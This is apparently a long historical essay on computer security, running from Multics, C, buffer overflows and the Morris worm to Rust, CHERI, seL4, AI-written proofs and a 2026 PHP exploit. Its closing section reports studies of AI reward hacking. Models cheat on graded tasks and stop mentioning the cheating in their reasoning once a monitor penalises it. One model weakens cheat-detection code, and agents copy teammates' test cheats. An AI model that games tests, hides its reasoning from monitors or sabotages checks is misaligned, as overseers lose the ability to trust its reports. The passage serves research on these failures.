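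None of these measures gave complete protection. If a routine on such a stack calls a second routine to fill its buffer, the second routine's return address lies above the buffer, where an overflow can reach it. Karger and Schell said only that the features made overflows much less likely. Because Multics ran at only about 80 sites, far fewer people searched it for flaws than later searched Unix or Windows.

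### Unix and C on cheap machines

Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, was one of MIT's partners on Multics. It withdrew in 1969 because of the cost and delays, and some of its programmers, including Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie, began to write a much smaller system, Unix. Ritchie designed C in the early 1970s so that they could write Unix in a language more convenient than machine code and still fit it on a small computer.

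C left out checks that would have taken time and memory. Each time a program uses an item in a list, a check has to compare the item's position with the list's lower and upper limits. If a loop runs four instructions per item, adding two comparisons and two jumps doubles that number. Later compilers can remove many of these checks by proving them unnecessary, but the small machines of the 1970s had little memory for such a compiler.

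Some customers thought the checks were worth the lost speed even on slower machines. In the early 1960s, the British computer scientist Tony Hoare and his team at the computer maker Elliott Brothers produced a compiler for the language ALGOL 60 that checked every reference to a list against the list's upper and lower limits. Years later, the company asked its customers whether they wanted an option to turn the checks off and make finished programs faster. They unanimously refused because they knew how often references fell outside the limits in everyday use. Hoare told this story in his 1980 Turing Award lecture, *The Emperor's Old Clothes*, and noted "with fear and horror" that language designers and users had still not learned the lesson. He said that other branches of engineering would long since have made leaving out such checks illegal.

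These customers were worried about their own mistakes, not about attackers. They were also deciding whether to give up a protection they already had, which is easier to value than one a buyer has never used. Still, the episode suggests that buyers don't always prefer speed. Buyers of Unix machines never had the choice, because C and the programs written in it came without the checks.

*Extracting the Lessons of Multics* (Shapiro, 2004) says Multics lost mainly on price. It calls Multics arguably "the perfect answer to the problems of 1964", but Honeywell announced it as a product in 1973, when DEC was already selling small PDP-11 computers that a single department could afford. Multics also depended on special hardware, so it could not move to cheaper machines. Unix could, because almost all of it was written in C. Moving Unix to a new computer meant adapting the C compiler first, so C spread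 along with Unix. AT&T licensed Unix to universities at a low price, and their graduates took C with them into industry.

Shapiro argued that a secure system can be built without segments and rings, using only two levels of privilege and hardware that divides memory into pages. He pointed to later secure systems that used nothing more. The cheapest processors of the 1970s lacked even these.

### Personal computers without protection

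Intel designed its 8086 processor in a hurry as a stopgap while it worked on a more ambitious chip, according to *The complex history of the Intel i960 RISC processor* (Shirriff 2023). It came out in 1978, and in 1981 IBM chose a version of it, the 8088, for its personal computer. Intel regarded IBM's order as one among many, and a vice-president later said, "We didn't realize it was the only win."

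The 8088 had one privilege level and no memory protection. A program gave each address as two numbers, which the processor combined:

address = 16 × segment + offset

Any program could use any value for either number, so it could reach all of the machine's million or so cells, including the operating system's. For instance, cells 36 to 39 held the address of the routine that ran whenever the user pressed a key. A program that replaced this with the address of its own routine would see everything the user typed.

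Legitimate programs did this too. Borland's SideKick, a popular program from 1984, intercepted the keyboard so that the user could open a notepad or calculator while working in another program. If Microsoft had closed off this part of memory, it would have disabled software that customers had paid for.

Because each personal computer had one user, developers saw no need to protect programs from one another. But users ran programs written by other people, and by the late 1980s viruses were spreading between personal computers on floppy disks. In the 1990s millions of owners connected their machines to the internet.

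Intel added protection with the 80286 of 1982, which had a *protected mode* that kept programs apart. But ordinary programs for the older chips could not run in this mode, and the processor could not return to the old mode without a reset. According to Shirriff, Bill Gates called the chip "brain-damaged". The 80386 of 1985 solved much of the problem by letting each old program run as if it had its own 8086. Even so, Windows 95 left parts of the system's memory open to every program so that older software would keep working. Most home users did not get a version of Windows with full separation until Windows XP in 2001.

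These processors also had memory segments, each with a size limit and a permission that controlled whether the processor could run its contents. Karger and Schell reported in 2002 that almost nobody used the segments except in systems built specifically for security, and that many operating systems had only recently begun to use the permission. Ordinary computers therefore had the hardware for two of the Multics defences for years before their software used it.

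### The protective chip that was too slow

Intel began to design a more ambitious chip, the iAPX 432, in 1975. Its programs used *access descriptors* instead of plain addresses. These were pointers that a program could not forge, and each one referred to a single object and listed what the program could do with it. The processor checked the permission and the object's size on every reference. The eight-cell buffer in the earlier example would have been an object of its own, so an attempt to write a ninth character would have failed. The reference monitor of 1972 was also supposed to check every access, but it worked with coarser units such as files and segments.

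The 432 reached the market in 1981, years late and spread over two large chips. *Instruction Sets and Beyond* (Colwell, Hitchcock and colleagues, 1985) reported that in early tests the 432 took 10 to 20 times as long as DEC's VAX-11/780. Few customers bought it, and it became a standard warning against putting too much into hardware.

To find out whether protection made the 432 slow, Colwell and colleagues simulated the chip step by step on small test programs. They attributed much of the delay to other decisions. The 432 had no fast on-chip storage for data, so it spent 25 to 40 per cent of its time waiting for memory. Its compiler did almost nothing to make code efficient. The chip also created a new protected environment for every call from one routine to another, whether or not the program needed one. Allowing ordinary calls where they were safe would have made one test run 20 per cent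 faster.

Smotherman, in *Intel 432 (1975–1985)*, summarises a later paper by Colwell and others, which estimated that the 432's style of protection would still slow programs by a factor of two to three after all the corrections. Colwell nevertheless insisted in 1995 that the chip was slow because "it got some basic things wrong". *Revisiting the Intel 432* (Cantrill 2008) uses the same evidence to argue that the basic mistakes followed from the concept, because the protective features had used up the space on the chip and the designers therefore left out registers and fast storage.

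Colwell gives good evidence that the protection explains only part of a tenfold or twentyfold difference in speed. But even a machine half as fast would have been difficult to sell. Processors became roughly 50 per cent faster each year from the mid-1980s, so a machine two to three times slower was about two or three years behind. A buyer comparing machines in a shop would have seen only that one ran at half the speed of the other.

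Intel used the design again in the i960, a processor it announced in 1988. It sold the chip in four versions, from a simple one at $174 to one with the full set of object protections. Shirriff found that all four were physically identical, so customers of the cheapest version received the protective circuits but never used them. Intel and Siemens built a line of secure, fault-tolerant computers around the full version, spent $430 million, and closed the venture in 1989 after 15 months. The full version remained in use in military aircraft such as the F-22 fighter, after the armed forces made it one of two standard designs.

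### Why nobody started again

Software was as much of an obstacle as speed. In about 1981, Intel gave some 432 systems to the computer science department at the University of California, Santa Barbara. A former student recalled in a forum discussion, *iAPX432*, that nobody there could see how to move Unix to them because the chip handled addresses so differently, and that the department could not afford to write everything from scratch, so the machines stood idle. DEC, by contrast, could put a small version of its VAX on a chip and sell it to people who already had compilers, operating systems and programs for it, as Colwell and colleagues pointed out in 1985.

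Security improvements that break existing programs become more expensive as more programs are written. Suppose an improvement in memory protection breaks one program in 20, and each broken program costs $50,000 to repair. The repairs cost $500,000 if 200 programs exist, but $50 million if the system's maker waits until there are 20,000. The benefit also grows as more people use the system, but it is spread over millions of users who cannot see it. The cost falls on software companies and on customers whose programs stop working, and they complain at once.

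Makers therefore added protection on top of the existing design, usually as an option. Karger and Schell wrote that many developers did not know these optional security features existed, and that customers who turned them on risked breaking their applications. Honeywell, by contrast, shipped the Multics security labels to every customer, so anyone who wrote a program for Multics had to make sure it worked with them.

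Security additions also made systems larger. One of the best known was SELinux, a set of mandatory access controls that the NSA developed for the Unix-like system Linux. Karger and Schell cited an estimate that the module and its example policy took up 1,767 kilobytes. The entire privileged core of Multics, already too large to verify, had taken up 628 kilobytes in 1973. They admitted that the comparison was inexact, but the SELinux figure did not include Linux itself.

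### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988, Robert T. Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to another over the internet. His father was chief scientist of the National Computer Security Center, the body that issued the Orange Book ratings. According to *A Failure to Learn from the Past* (Spafford 2003), the worm affected an estimated 3,000 to 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the network. It did not destroy files, but it infected the same machines repeatedly until many could do no other work.

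One of the worm's methods was a buffer overflow. Many Unix machines ran a service that gave out information about their users, and it read each request with *gets*, a standard C routine that copies a line of input without checking its length. The service had reserved 512 bytes for the request, but the worm sent 536. The extra 24 bytes changed the return address so that the processor jumped into the buffer and started a command program that the worm controlled.

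The worm also got in through Sendmail, the program that delivered electronic mail. Sendmail had a debugging option that let a tester send commands in place of a recipient's address, and many manufacturers and administrators had left it on. Ware's task force had described such innocent trap doors in 1970. The worm guessed passwords too, succeeding for more than half of the accounts at some sites, and used lists of machines that accepted each other's users without a password. A safer language would have closed the first route but none of these.

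Programmers at Berkeley published the first countermeasures within 12 hours, and most machines were back on the network within a week. These repairs closed the particular holes the worm had used. The C standard that the American National Standards Institute adopted a year later still included *gets*, because its committee regarded the routine as long-established practice. The routine remained in the standard until 2011. Spafford wrote in 2003 that programmers had created hundreds more overflows in the 15 years since the worm.

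### Defences and new attacks

In 1996 a writer who called himself Aleph One published step-by-step instructions for overflow attacks in the online magazine *Phrack*. Makers of compilers and operating systems then began to add defences meant to protect programs that still contained the error. Attackers found ways round each of them.

| Defence | How it works | How attackers responded |
|---|---|---|
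| Secret value on the stack (1998) | The program puts a secret number below the return address and stops if the number has changed | They read the number first, or overwrite other data |
| Data that cannot run (Windows, 2004) | The processor refuses to run instructions from a buffer | They send the processor to code that is already in the program |
| Random addresses (Linux from 2001, Windows from 2007) | The system puts code and data in a different place each time | They use another flaw to read an address and work out the rest |

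The second defence was standard on Multics three decades before Windows adopted it. Had all systems used it from the beginning, attackers might have turned sooner to reusing code already in the program. In 2007 the computer scientist Hovav Shacham showed that an attacker can perform almost any computation by joining short fragments of a program's own instructions. Later researchers showed that an attacker can also make a program do what they want by changing only its data, while the program still follows its normal instructions.

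Attackers often learn the secret number or the address through a stray read, which early designers had thought harmless.

Williams-King and colleagues conclude that no defence has withstood further scrutiny from attackers. None is a complete solution, but the defences did make attacks harder. Matt Miller, a security engineer at Microsoft, reported in 2019 that reliable attacks on its products had become more costly and difficult to develop, according to PortSwigger's *Exploit mitigation can only go so far*. Unlike the patches of the 1970s, each defence also hinders attacks on flaws that nobody has found yet.

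### The 70 per cent figure

Most serious security flaws receive an entry in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Microsoft's *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019) reported that about 70 per cent of the flaws to which the company assigned a CVE entry each year were errors in the use of memory. Microsoft (2019) added that the share had hardly changed for more than a decade, despite what a further post (2019) listed as code reviews, training and automatic checking tools.

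Google published a similar figure for its Chrome browser in 2020. About 70 per cent of the 912 flaws of high or critical severity found since 2015 in publicly released versions were memory errors. Microsoft's figure, by contrast, covered all its catalogued flaws. Other counts vary more. In slides, Miller (2020) gives the share as about 60 per cent for serious flaws in Chrome, 66 per cent for Apple's iOS 12, 72 per cent for macOS 10.14 and 90 per cent for Android.

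Not all of these errors are buffer overflows. About half of those in Chrome were *use-after-free* errors, in which one part of a program gives up a piece of memory, another part starts to use it, and the first part then goes back to it through an old address. PL/I's string lengths would not have prevented these. The figures cover only the flaws that people found and reported, and researchers look hardest for the kinds they know how to exploit. They do not mean that memory errors cause 70 per cent of break-ins, many of which start with a stolen password. But the share stayed the same through ten years of training and better tools, which is strong evidence that the languages themselves, mostly C and its descendant C++, are the cause.

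### Had security got worse?

Karger and Schell argued in 2002 that security had "gotten worse, not better". In 1974 they had recommended Multics only for a closed environment. By 2002, they wrote, governments and companies were running weaker systems than Multics on the open internet, with software from unknown sources.

They were right that computers had become more exposed. But in judging the security of the products themselves, they compared the best system of 1974 with the ordinary systems of 2002. The ordinary systems of the early 1970s were weak too, so mainstream products had stagnated more than they had declined, and some things had improved, such as the encryption of connections between computers. Schell also had a commercial interest in the argument. His company sold GEMSOS, one of the two kernels the paper cited as proof that strong security was practical. The other was DEC's cancelled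 VAX kernel.

The paper offered four possible explanations for why people used such weak systems. The products might be more secure than the two men believed, attackers might be less capable or motivated, the information might be less valuable, or people might be unable or unwilling to see that they needed something better. The two men plainly favoured the last explanation. They also reported that manufacturers blamed customers for not paying for security, while customers said that no major manufacturer had ever offered it.

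The paper's list leaves out how hard it was to abandon the old designs. By 2002 a manufacturer could have agreed with everything in the paper and still built its next version on the previous one, because its customers' programs would not run on anything else.

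## Which remedies were adopted later, and why then

Microsoft was in this position in 2002, and it changed course anyway. It kept the design of Windows and changed how its engineers worked.

### Microsoft after the worms

In the summer and autumn of 2001 two worms, Code Red and Nimda, spread through Microsoft's web server software. The advisory firm Gartner advised companies hit by both worms to look for a replacement. The Air Force's chief information officer warned Microsoft that the service would give its business to suppliers with better security. In 1976 some Air Force executives had expected customers to make industry solve the security problem, and a quarter of a century later the Air Force was one of the customers pressing it to do so.

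On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, sent all employees a memo telling them to choose security whenever it conflicted with new features. In February about 8,500 people stopped developing Windows, took training and searched their own code for flaws. Managers had planned for one month, but the work took about two, and Microsoft put the cost at around $100 million. The company already dominated its market, so the delay did not let a rival get ahead.

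In 2004, after two more worms, Microsoft made the effort permanent as the Security Development Lifecycle. Steven Lipner, who had cancelled DEC's VAX security kernel, led it. Engineers had to take yearly training, work out, before building a design, how someone might attack it, stop using the most dangerous C routines, and run tools that searched for errors. A final review could hold up a release. Under the Orange Book, outsiders had examined documents about a finished product, whereas Lipner's process had engineers look for flaws while they were still writing the code. It required no security kernel, labels or proofs.

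| Earlier product | Later product | What Microsoft counted | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 | Windows Server 2003 | Serious security bulletins in the first year | 62 | 24 |
| Windows XP | Windows Vista | Flaws disclosed in the first year | 119 | 66 |
| SQL Server 2000 | SQL Server 2005 | Flaws disclosed in the first three years | 34 | 3 |

Microsoft made the count itself, and the number of known flaws depends on how hard people look. But more researchers were examining the later products, so the comparison probably understates the improvement. The Blaster worm provides a second kind of evidence of improvement. The overflow it exploited in August 2003 was also in Windows Server 2003, where the two-month search had missed it. The worm could crash that system but not take it over, because Microsoft had compiled the system to place a secret value on the stack.

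The process reduced the number of flaws and made them harder to exploit, but memory errors stayed at about 70 per cent of the total. Microsoft was still writing Windows in C and C++.

### Phones had no old programs to protect

Apple released the iPhone in 2007 without any programs from outside developers. It opened its App Store in 2008, and the first Android phone went on sale that autumn. Both systems run each app in a *sandbox*, where it can reach only its own files unless the system grants it more access. Android is built on Linux, which already kept users out of one another's files with a mechanism from time-sharing systems, so Android registers each app as a separate user.

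Suppose a weather app is a Trojan horse that tries to read the password stored by a banking app. On Windows XP, both programs would have run as the same user, so the system would have opened the file. Android treats the two apps as different users, so Linux denies the request.

An app could still choose to share its files, and a flaw in a privileged program could still give an attacker control of the whole phone. In 2013 Google therefore began to add SELinux, the NSA's system of mandatory access controls, which the agency's engineers had adapted for Android. SELinux mainly uses *type enforcement*, which lists the types of program that may use each type of file. Earl Boebert of Honeywell and Richard Kain had proposed this in 1985 as an alternative to ranking everything by security level. Apple built its sandbox on a framework that developers of the free system FreeBSD had written with money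 from DARPA (formerly ARPA). The defence agencies paid for much of the mechanism, and the two phone makers paid to put it in every phone they sold, without customers having to ask for it.

When the NSA's engineers ran published attacks against their version of Android, its rules stopped several that had taken full control of ordinary phones. Google reported that in 2018 harmful apps were on 0.08 per cent of devices that installed apps only from its store, and on 0.68 per cent of those that also used other sources. People who install apps from elsewhere may take more risks, so the store may not explain the whole difference. The prices of attacks also rose. In 2019 the broker Zerodium offered up to $2.5 million for a way to silently take over an Android phone, and at most $1 million for one against Windows, though high prices partly reflect how much governments want to read phones.

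Microsoft's Windows RT tablets, released in 2012, ran outside programs only if they came from Microsoft's store and stayed in a sandbox. This was much the same protection that Apple offered, and Microsoft had more experience with developers. But the tablets looked like Windows computers and could not run the programs people already owned. In 2013 Microsoft wrote off $900 million on unsold stock. The tablets had other weaknesses, including a poorly stocked store, but the missing old programs were the most obvious difference from Apple's case.

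Phones are still far from the 1972 panel's design. Their kernels run to millions of lines, and companies such as NSO Group sell governments spyware that gets past the phones' protections by combining several flaws. The rules also cannot control what an app does with data the user lets it have. In 2013 the US Federal Trade Commission acted against the maker of a popular flashlight app, a Trojan horse that had stayed within its permissions while sending users' locations to advertisers.

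### Safe languages for new code only

Languages that prevent memory errors were common by the late 1990s, but most of them, such as Java, relied on a *garbage collector*. This routine periodically interrupts a program to reclaim memory it no longer needs, which makes such languages awkward for the core of an operating system. Rust, sponsored by the browser maker Mozilla and first released in a stable version in 2015, works without one. Its compiler gives every piece of memory a single owner and rejects any program that might use the memory after the owner has given it up. This check happens before the program runs, so it doesn't slow the program down. Rust still checks positions in lists while the program runs, as Hoare's customers had wanted. Programmers can suspend some of the rules in blocks they mark as *unsafe*, so reviewers at least know where to look.

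Google allowed Rust in Android's own code in 2021. It did not rewrite the existing C and C++, and concentrated on new code.

| Year | Memory errors among Android's vulnerabilities | Share of all its vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2022 | 85 | 35% |
| 2024 | fewer than 50 | 24% |
| 2025 | – | below 20% |

Most of Android was still old C and C++ throughout, so the size of the fall needs explaining. Google's engineers argued in 2024 that memory flaws are concentrated in new code, because people find and repair them as the code ages. Depending on the data used, code five years old had between 3.4 and 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. If the decline is steady,

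flaws per line after *t* years = flaws per line when new × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

where *h* is the time in which the number halves. A factor of 3.4 in five years means that *h* is about 2.8 years, and a factor of 7.4 means about 1.7 years. A company that stopped adding unsafe code could therefore expect its memory flaws to fall by a factor of 3.4 to 7.4 in five years without rewriting anything. Android's fell by a factor of at least 4.5 between 2019 and 2024, which fits, although Google had not stopped writing C altogether and was adding other defences too.

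Google had a commercial reason to keep using Rust in Android. By November 2025 Android contained about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory vulnerability, before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++. Google also withdrew Rust changes about a quarter as often as C and C++ changes, and reviewers spent 25 per cent less time on the Rust changes. These figures all come from Google, which has an interest in defending its choice. But programmers who save time by using a safe language have a reason to use it even if customers do not care about security.

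The method avoids the expense of starting again, which had kept the old designs in use for decades. However, it assumes that old code becomes safe with age. Google's data cover only the flaws that people found, so a flaw that nobody could find or exploit would not appear in them.

### CHERI

If nobody will rewrite a piece of software, the hardware has to protect it. In 2010 researchers at SRI and the University of Cambridge began to design CHERI, a set of additions to ordinary processors. Peter Neumann, who had worked on PSOS in the 1970s, was one of its leaders, and DARPA paid for much of it. CHERI replaces each memory address in a program with a *capability*, which contains the address, the limits of the memory area it refers to, and the permitted uses. The processor checks the limits and permitted uses at every access, and a hidden tag bit keeps programs from forging capabilities. Intel's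 432 had worked on a similar principle, but it was slow because it lacked fast storage and ordinary instructions, which CHERI keeps.

Old C programs mostly run on CHERI after recompiling. In 2021 Cambridge researchers adapted about 6 million lines of desktop software by changing roughly 1,600 of them, or 0.026 per cent. Microsoft's engineers estimated in 2020 that CHERI, with some further measures, would have blocked at least two thirds of the memory flaws the company had dealt with in 2019.

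The chip designer Arm produced a prototype CHERI processor called Morello in 2022, under a British programme funded by government and industry. Small companies have since developed CHERI processors for embedded devices, but ordinary phones and desktop computers do not use CHERI. To adopt it, a manufacturer would have to redesign its processors, and the benefit would come only after software companies had recompiled their programs.

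Phone makers have chosen a less demanding measure called *memory tagging*, which has let old apps continue to work. The processor gives each small block of memory a four-bit label and checks that the address a program uses has the same label. There are 16 possible labels, so a random wrong access has about a 1 in 16 chance of passing the check. Google offered memory tagging as an option on a phone in 2023, and Apple turned it on by default for the most exposed parts of the iPhone 17 in 2025.

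### Proof, first by hand and then by machine

The system closest to the panel's original remedy is seL4, a *microkernel*, which handles little more than memory, scheduling and messages between programs. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues at the Australian research centre NICTA reported that they had proved its 8,700 lines of C correct against a specification. The proof was 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years. At 250 days a year, this is fewer than two lines of C a day, slightly below the rate specialists had estimated in the 1980s. The team proved more about each line than the earlier projects had, but proof had hardly become less laborious.

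The first seL4 proof assumed that the compiler and the hardware worked correctly. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler and proved a form of noninterference that did not cover timing channels. DARPA paid to put seL4 into an unmanned helicopter. Attackers who already controlled one part of its software failed to reach the flight controls, which is stronger evidence than an ordinary failed attack because it matched what had been proved. In 2021 Australia's national research agency, which had taken over the team, ended its support. Like Project Guardian, the project lost its sponsor while it was succeeding, but its members found other funding and continued.

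Artificial intelligence has since made it easier to prove that software is correct. A *proof checker* is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that writing proofs is therefore an ideal job for language models, since the checker rejects invalid proofs and the models can try again. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* described an early version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that could complete many complex steps but needed an expert to direct it.

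On 22 October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem published proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which are ready-made software that other programs use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) explains that the team began with *fuzz tests* that Google already ran on these libraries. A fuzz test is a small program that feeds a library large numbers of random inputs and watches for a crash. The team converted each test into a mathematical statement for Claude to prove.

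According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), a project proved that 239 compiled test programs end normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Testing could never establish this, because it reaches only a tiny part of the possible inputs.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 180 million lines of proof, roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. While writing the proofs, Claude found and drafted fixes for hundreds of errors that the random tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in a widely used library for reading XML files. The proofs are about the machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler, which Walker in 1980 thought impossible to verify.

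The guarantee holds only for a mathematical model of one type of processor, RISC-V, and of the Linux system around the program, while most phones and servers use other processors. It covers only the functions that the tests call. It does not cover whether the library gives the right answers or keeps secrets. A trap door like the ones planted in Multics does not cause a crash, so a library containing one could still pass a proof of this kind.

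A verified program can also be affected by errors in software that its proof doesn't cover. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes describes testing a verified data compression program and finding a buffer overflow in the unverified supporting software that ran it.

### The PHP emergency

The day before Anthropic's announcement, programmers released an urgent fix for two flaws in PHP, a language that runs on the servers of around 70 per cent of websites. PHP's core is written in C, and one of the flaws had been known for two years.

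In 2024 a developer fixing something else noticed that PHP could damage its own memory. If a request used up its memory allowance at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished internal data behind and later treat it as valid. Nobody could turn this into an attack. The security team drafted several repairs, but each would have broken existing programs, given attackers a new way to overload servers, or forced changes on the many outsiders who write extensions. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree on a repair. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) called the delay a "structural failure" and blamed the team's decision-making and lack of resources.

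On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif reported a working attack that used the same fault and needed no password. OpenAI reported the same cause that day. According to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, OpenAI had paid for Calif's audit, and Calif used OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. Calif said it had used only models that anyone could buy, and that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model. Work on the suspected fault had stalled for two years, but it became the team's top priority as soon as somebody demonstrated the attack. The repair took ten weeks. According to Pearlman (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, it changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines, which made it much closer to a partial redesign than to an ordinary patch.

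The flaws nearly stayed secret until the release, but their reference numbers began to circulate online the day before, and Calif published a video of its attack by mistake. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reported attempts from 17 October, four days before the repair. The attempts multiplied after the release, but *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) found that the expected wave of break-ins had not come. Whittaker credited the early warning given to large hosting companies and the difficulty of the attack, and noted that many servers remained unrepaired. In November PHP's developers repaired seven more critical flaws. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported that one of them existed because the October repair was incomplete. Commentators were still arguing in December over whether the alarm had been excessive.

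### Patching against redesign when flaws are cheap to find

Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours* reports a similar case, in which a security firm spent about $25 using a version of the same model to find a way to take over sites that run the publishing software WordPress. The 1972 panel had put the cost of breaking into a freshly patched system at $8,000. The $25 excludes the experts' time and any failed attempts, but the cost has still fallen a long way. Attackers also study patches. UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026) describes a WordPress flaw that attackers were exploiting an hour and a half after its patch was released in July 2026.

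Cheap searching does not necessarily favour the attacker. In Ross Anderson's calculation of 2001, a defender who tested for 10 million hours found only 1 per cent of a product's million bugs. Suppose AI makes an hour of testing a thousand times as productive for both sides. The defender's effort is then worth 10 billion hours, ten times the average needed per bug, and the expected number of bugs left is

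1,000,000 × e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 45

An attacker who can now do in 1,000 hours what used to take a million has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding any particular one of these flaws in a year. He can expect to find one about every 22 years, instead of one a year. Patching would therefore work, though the calculation had made it look hopeless.

This result requires the defender to search first, repair everything found, and install the repairs on customers' machines. OpenAI's view that defenders have a head start depends on the same conditions. A large company with automatic updates can come close to meeting them, but PHP's small team could not. Between July and mid-October it worked through more than 100 reports that proved invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce, while publishing 15 real flaws. Repairing flaws has replaced finding them as the scarce skill. Anthropic has confirmed many flaws in other people's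 software that it has not yet reported because it lacks the capacity.

The PHP flaws also weaken the case for leaving old C code alone, since they had existed for more than a decade in parts of the program that almost every request uses. If AI models can exploit old errors that people had dismissed as harmless, the decline that Google measured may partly reflect the limits of human searchers. Redesign has therefore become more valuable for software that few people maintain and many people are slow to update. It also takes less work than before, because the same models can write proofs and translate code. But the PHP team already had candidate repairs in 2024 and lacked agreement on whose programs to break.

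### The forecast of 2002

Karger and Schell ended their 2002 paper by calling it unthinkable that another thirty years could pass without either horrific disasters that deprived society of much of the value of computers, or the delivery of effective security in products. Neither has happened in the 24 years since, though the period they gave runs until 2032.

In 2017 the malicious program NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, and the White House estimated the damage at $10 billion. Despite losses on this scale, more people depend on computers now than in 2002. An ordinary phone protects its owner better than any mass-market computer of 2002 could, but it lacks the verified kernel that the two men meant by effective security, and companies still run servers on software such as PHP. So far, makers have adopted partial remedies and society has tolerated the remaining losses,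 an outcome the forecast did not include.

Karger and Schell's main fear was a trap door planted by a professional, and the remedies of the past two decades do least against it. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long, and traced the delay to a trap door in xz, a free compression library that many Linux systems use. Somebody had spent more than two years winning the trust of the library's maintainer to plant it. Like the trap door Karger and Schell put into Multics, it opened only for the holder of a secret key. It had reached only test versions of the major Linux systems. Neither a memory-safe language nor a proof that the library never crashes would have stopped it.

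## What AI labs warned of early and what they then built

Most of the people who warned about shared computers worked for the government, while other people designed the machines that customers bought. In artificial intelligence (AI), the two groups overlap. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who described several dangers of the technology in 2016 as researchers at Google, co-founded the AI company Anthropic five years later. John Schulman, one of their co-authors, had already helped found its main competitor, OpenAI. Both companies knew about the warnings and, unlike Schell, controlled their own budgets.

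### Reward hacking

Developers train many AI systems by *reinforcement learning*, in which a person or a program scores what the system does and training adjusts the system to do more of whatever scored well. *Reward hacking* occurs when the system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess. The robot can get the full reward by covering the mess or switching off its camera.

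They thought a system would have to be quite sophisticated to do this dangerously, and that this might explain why few people had studied the problem. Harmless examples soon followed. In December 2016 OpenAI described a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly. It never finished the race but scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

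The 2016 paper also proposed defences. Designers could combine several rewards so that no single trick satisfies them all, plant deliberate flaws to detect a system that exploits them, or isolate the system from the mechanism that scores it. The paper also suggested that a small, highly reliable core might keep the rest of the system within bounds, much like the core the Air Force panel had wanted in 1972. These were all proposals for research, and none was a finished technique.

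*Language models* are programs that have learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The problem became practical when companies began to train them on programming problems that a computer can grade. Suppose a company uses 100,000 problems, and 2 per cent of them contain a test with a wrong expected answer. A correct program fails on those 2,000 problems, and only a program that recognises the test and prints the wrong answer passes. Training rewards this trick just as it rewards a correct solution, so each time the model happens on the trick, it becomes more likely to use it again.

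In June 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at tasks resembling AI research. On a broader set of tasks, mostly in software, it cheated in fewer than 1 per cent of attempts. METR thought the rates differed probably because the model could read the scoring program in the research tasks. If so, the 2016 advice to isolate a system from its scoring would have prevented much of the cheating.

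Penalising a model in training whenever it is caught cheating can teach it to hide the cheating. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and in March 2025 researchers at OpenAI had a second model read that reasoning. It caught 95 per cent of the cheating, against 60 per cent when it saw only the model's actions. When the researchers then penalised the cheating it caught, models under strong training pressure went on cheating but stopped mentioning it in their reasoning, which weakened the best means of detection. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites a later finding that models can learn such concealment even when developers penalise only their final actions, and that it carries over to new tasks.

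In November 2025 researchers at Anthropic reported that when they let a model learn to cheat on programming exercises from the company's real training, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When they asked it to work on code for detecting cheats, it weakened the code in 12 per cent of attempts. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that exercise cut the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90 per cent, although the model still cheated almost every time. The researchers proposed that a model which learns to do one forbidden thing tends to do others, and that permission breaks the link. Anthropic said it had begun to use the method for its products.

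### Cheating that spreads

Companies now often run models as *agents*, which complete tasks in many steps, open files, run code, and sometimes work in teams. Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School tested what happens when such agents can see each other's work. His 17 experiments used programming problems in which one visible test had a wrong expected answer. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could therefore only fail the test or report it, because passing required cheating.

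Most of the figures come from one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which accounted for about 16,000 of the roughly 20,000 agents.

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from others (working alone) | 7% |
| An empty team record, and a statement that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted | 33% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

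The last row is the strongest evidence that better inspection may not solve the problem. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record used one themselves. In another experiment, adding a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96 to 68 per cent.

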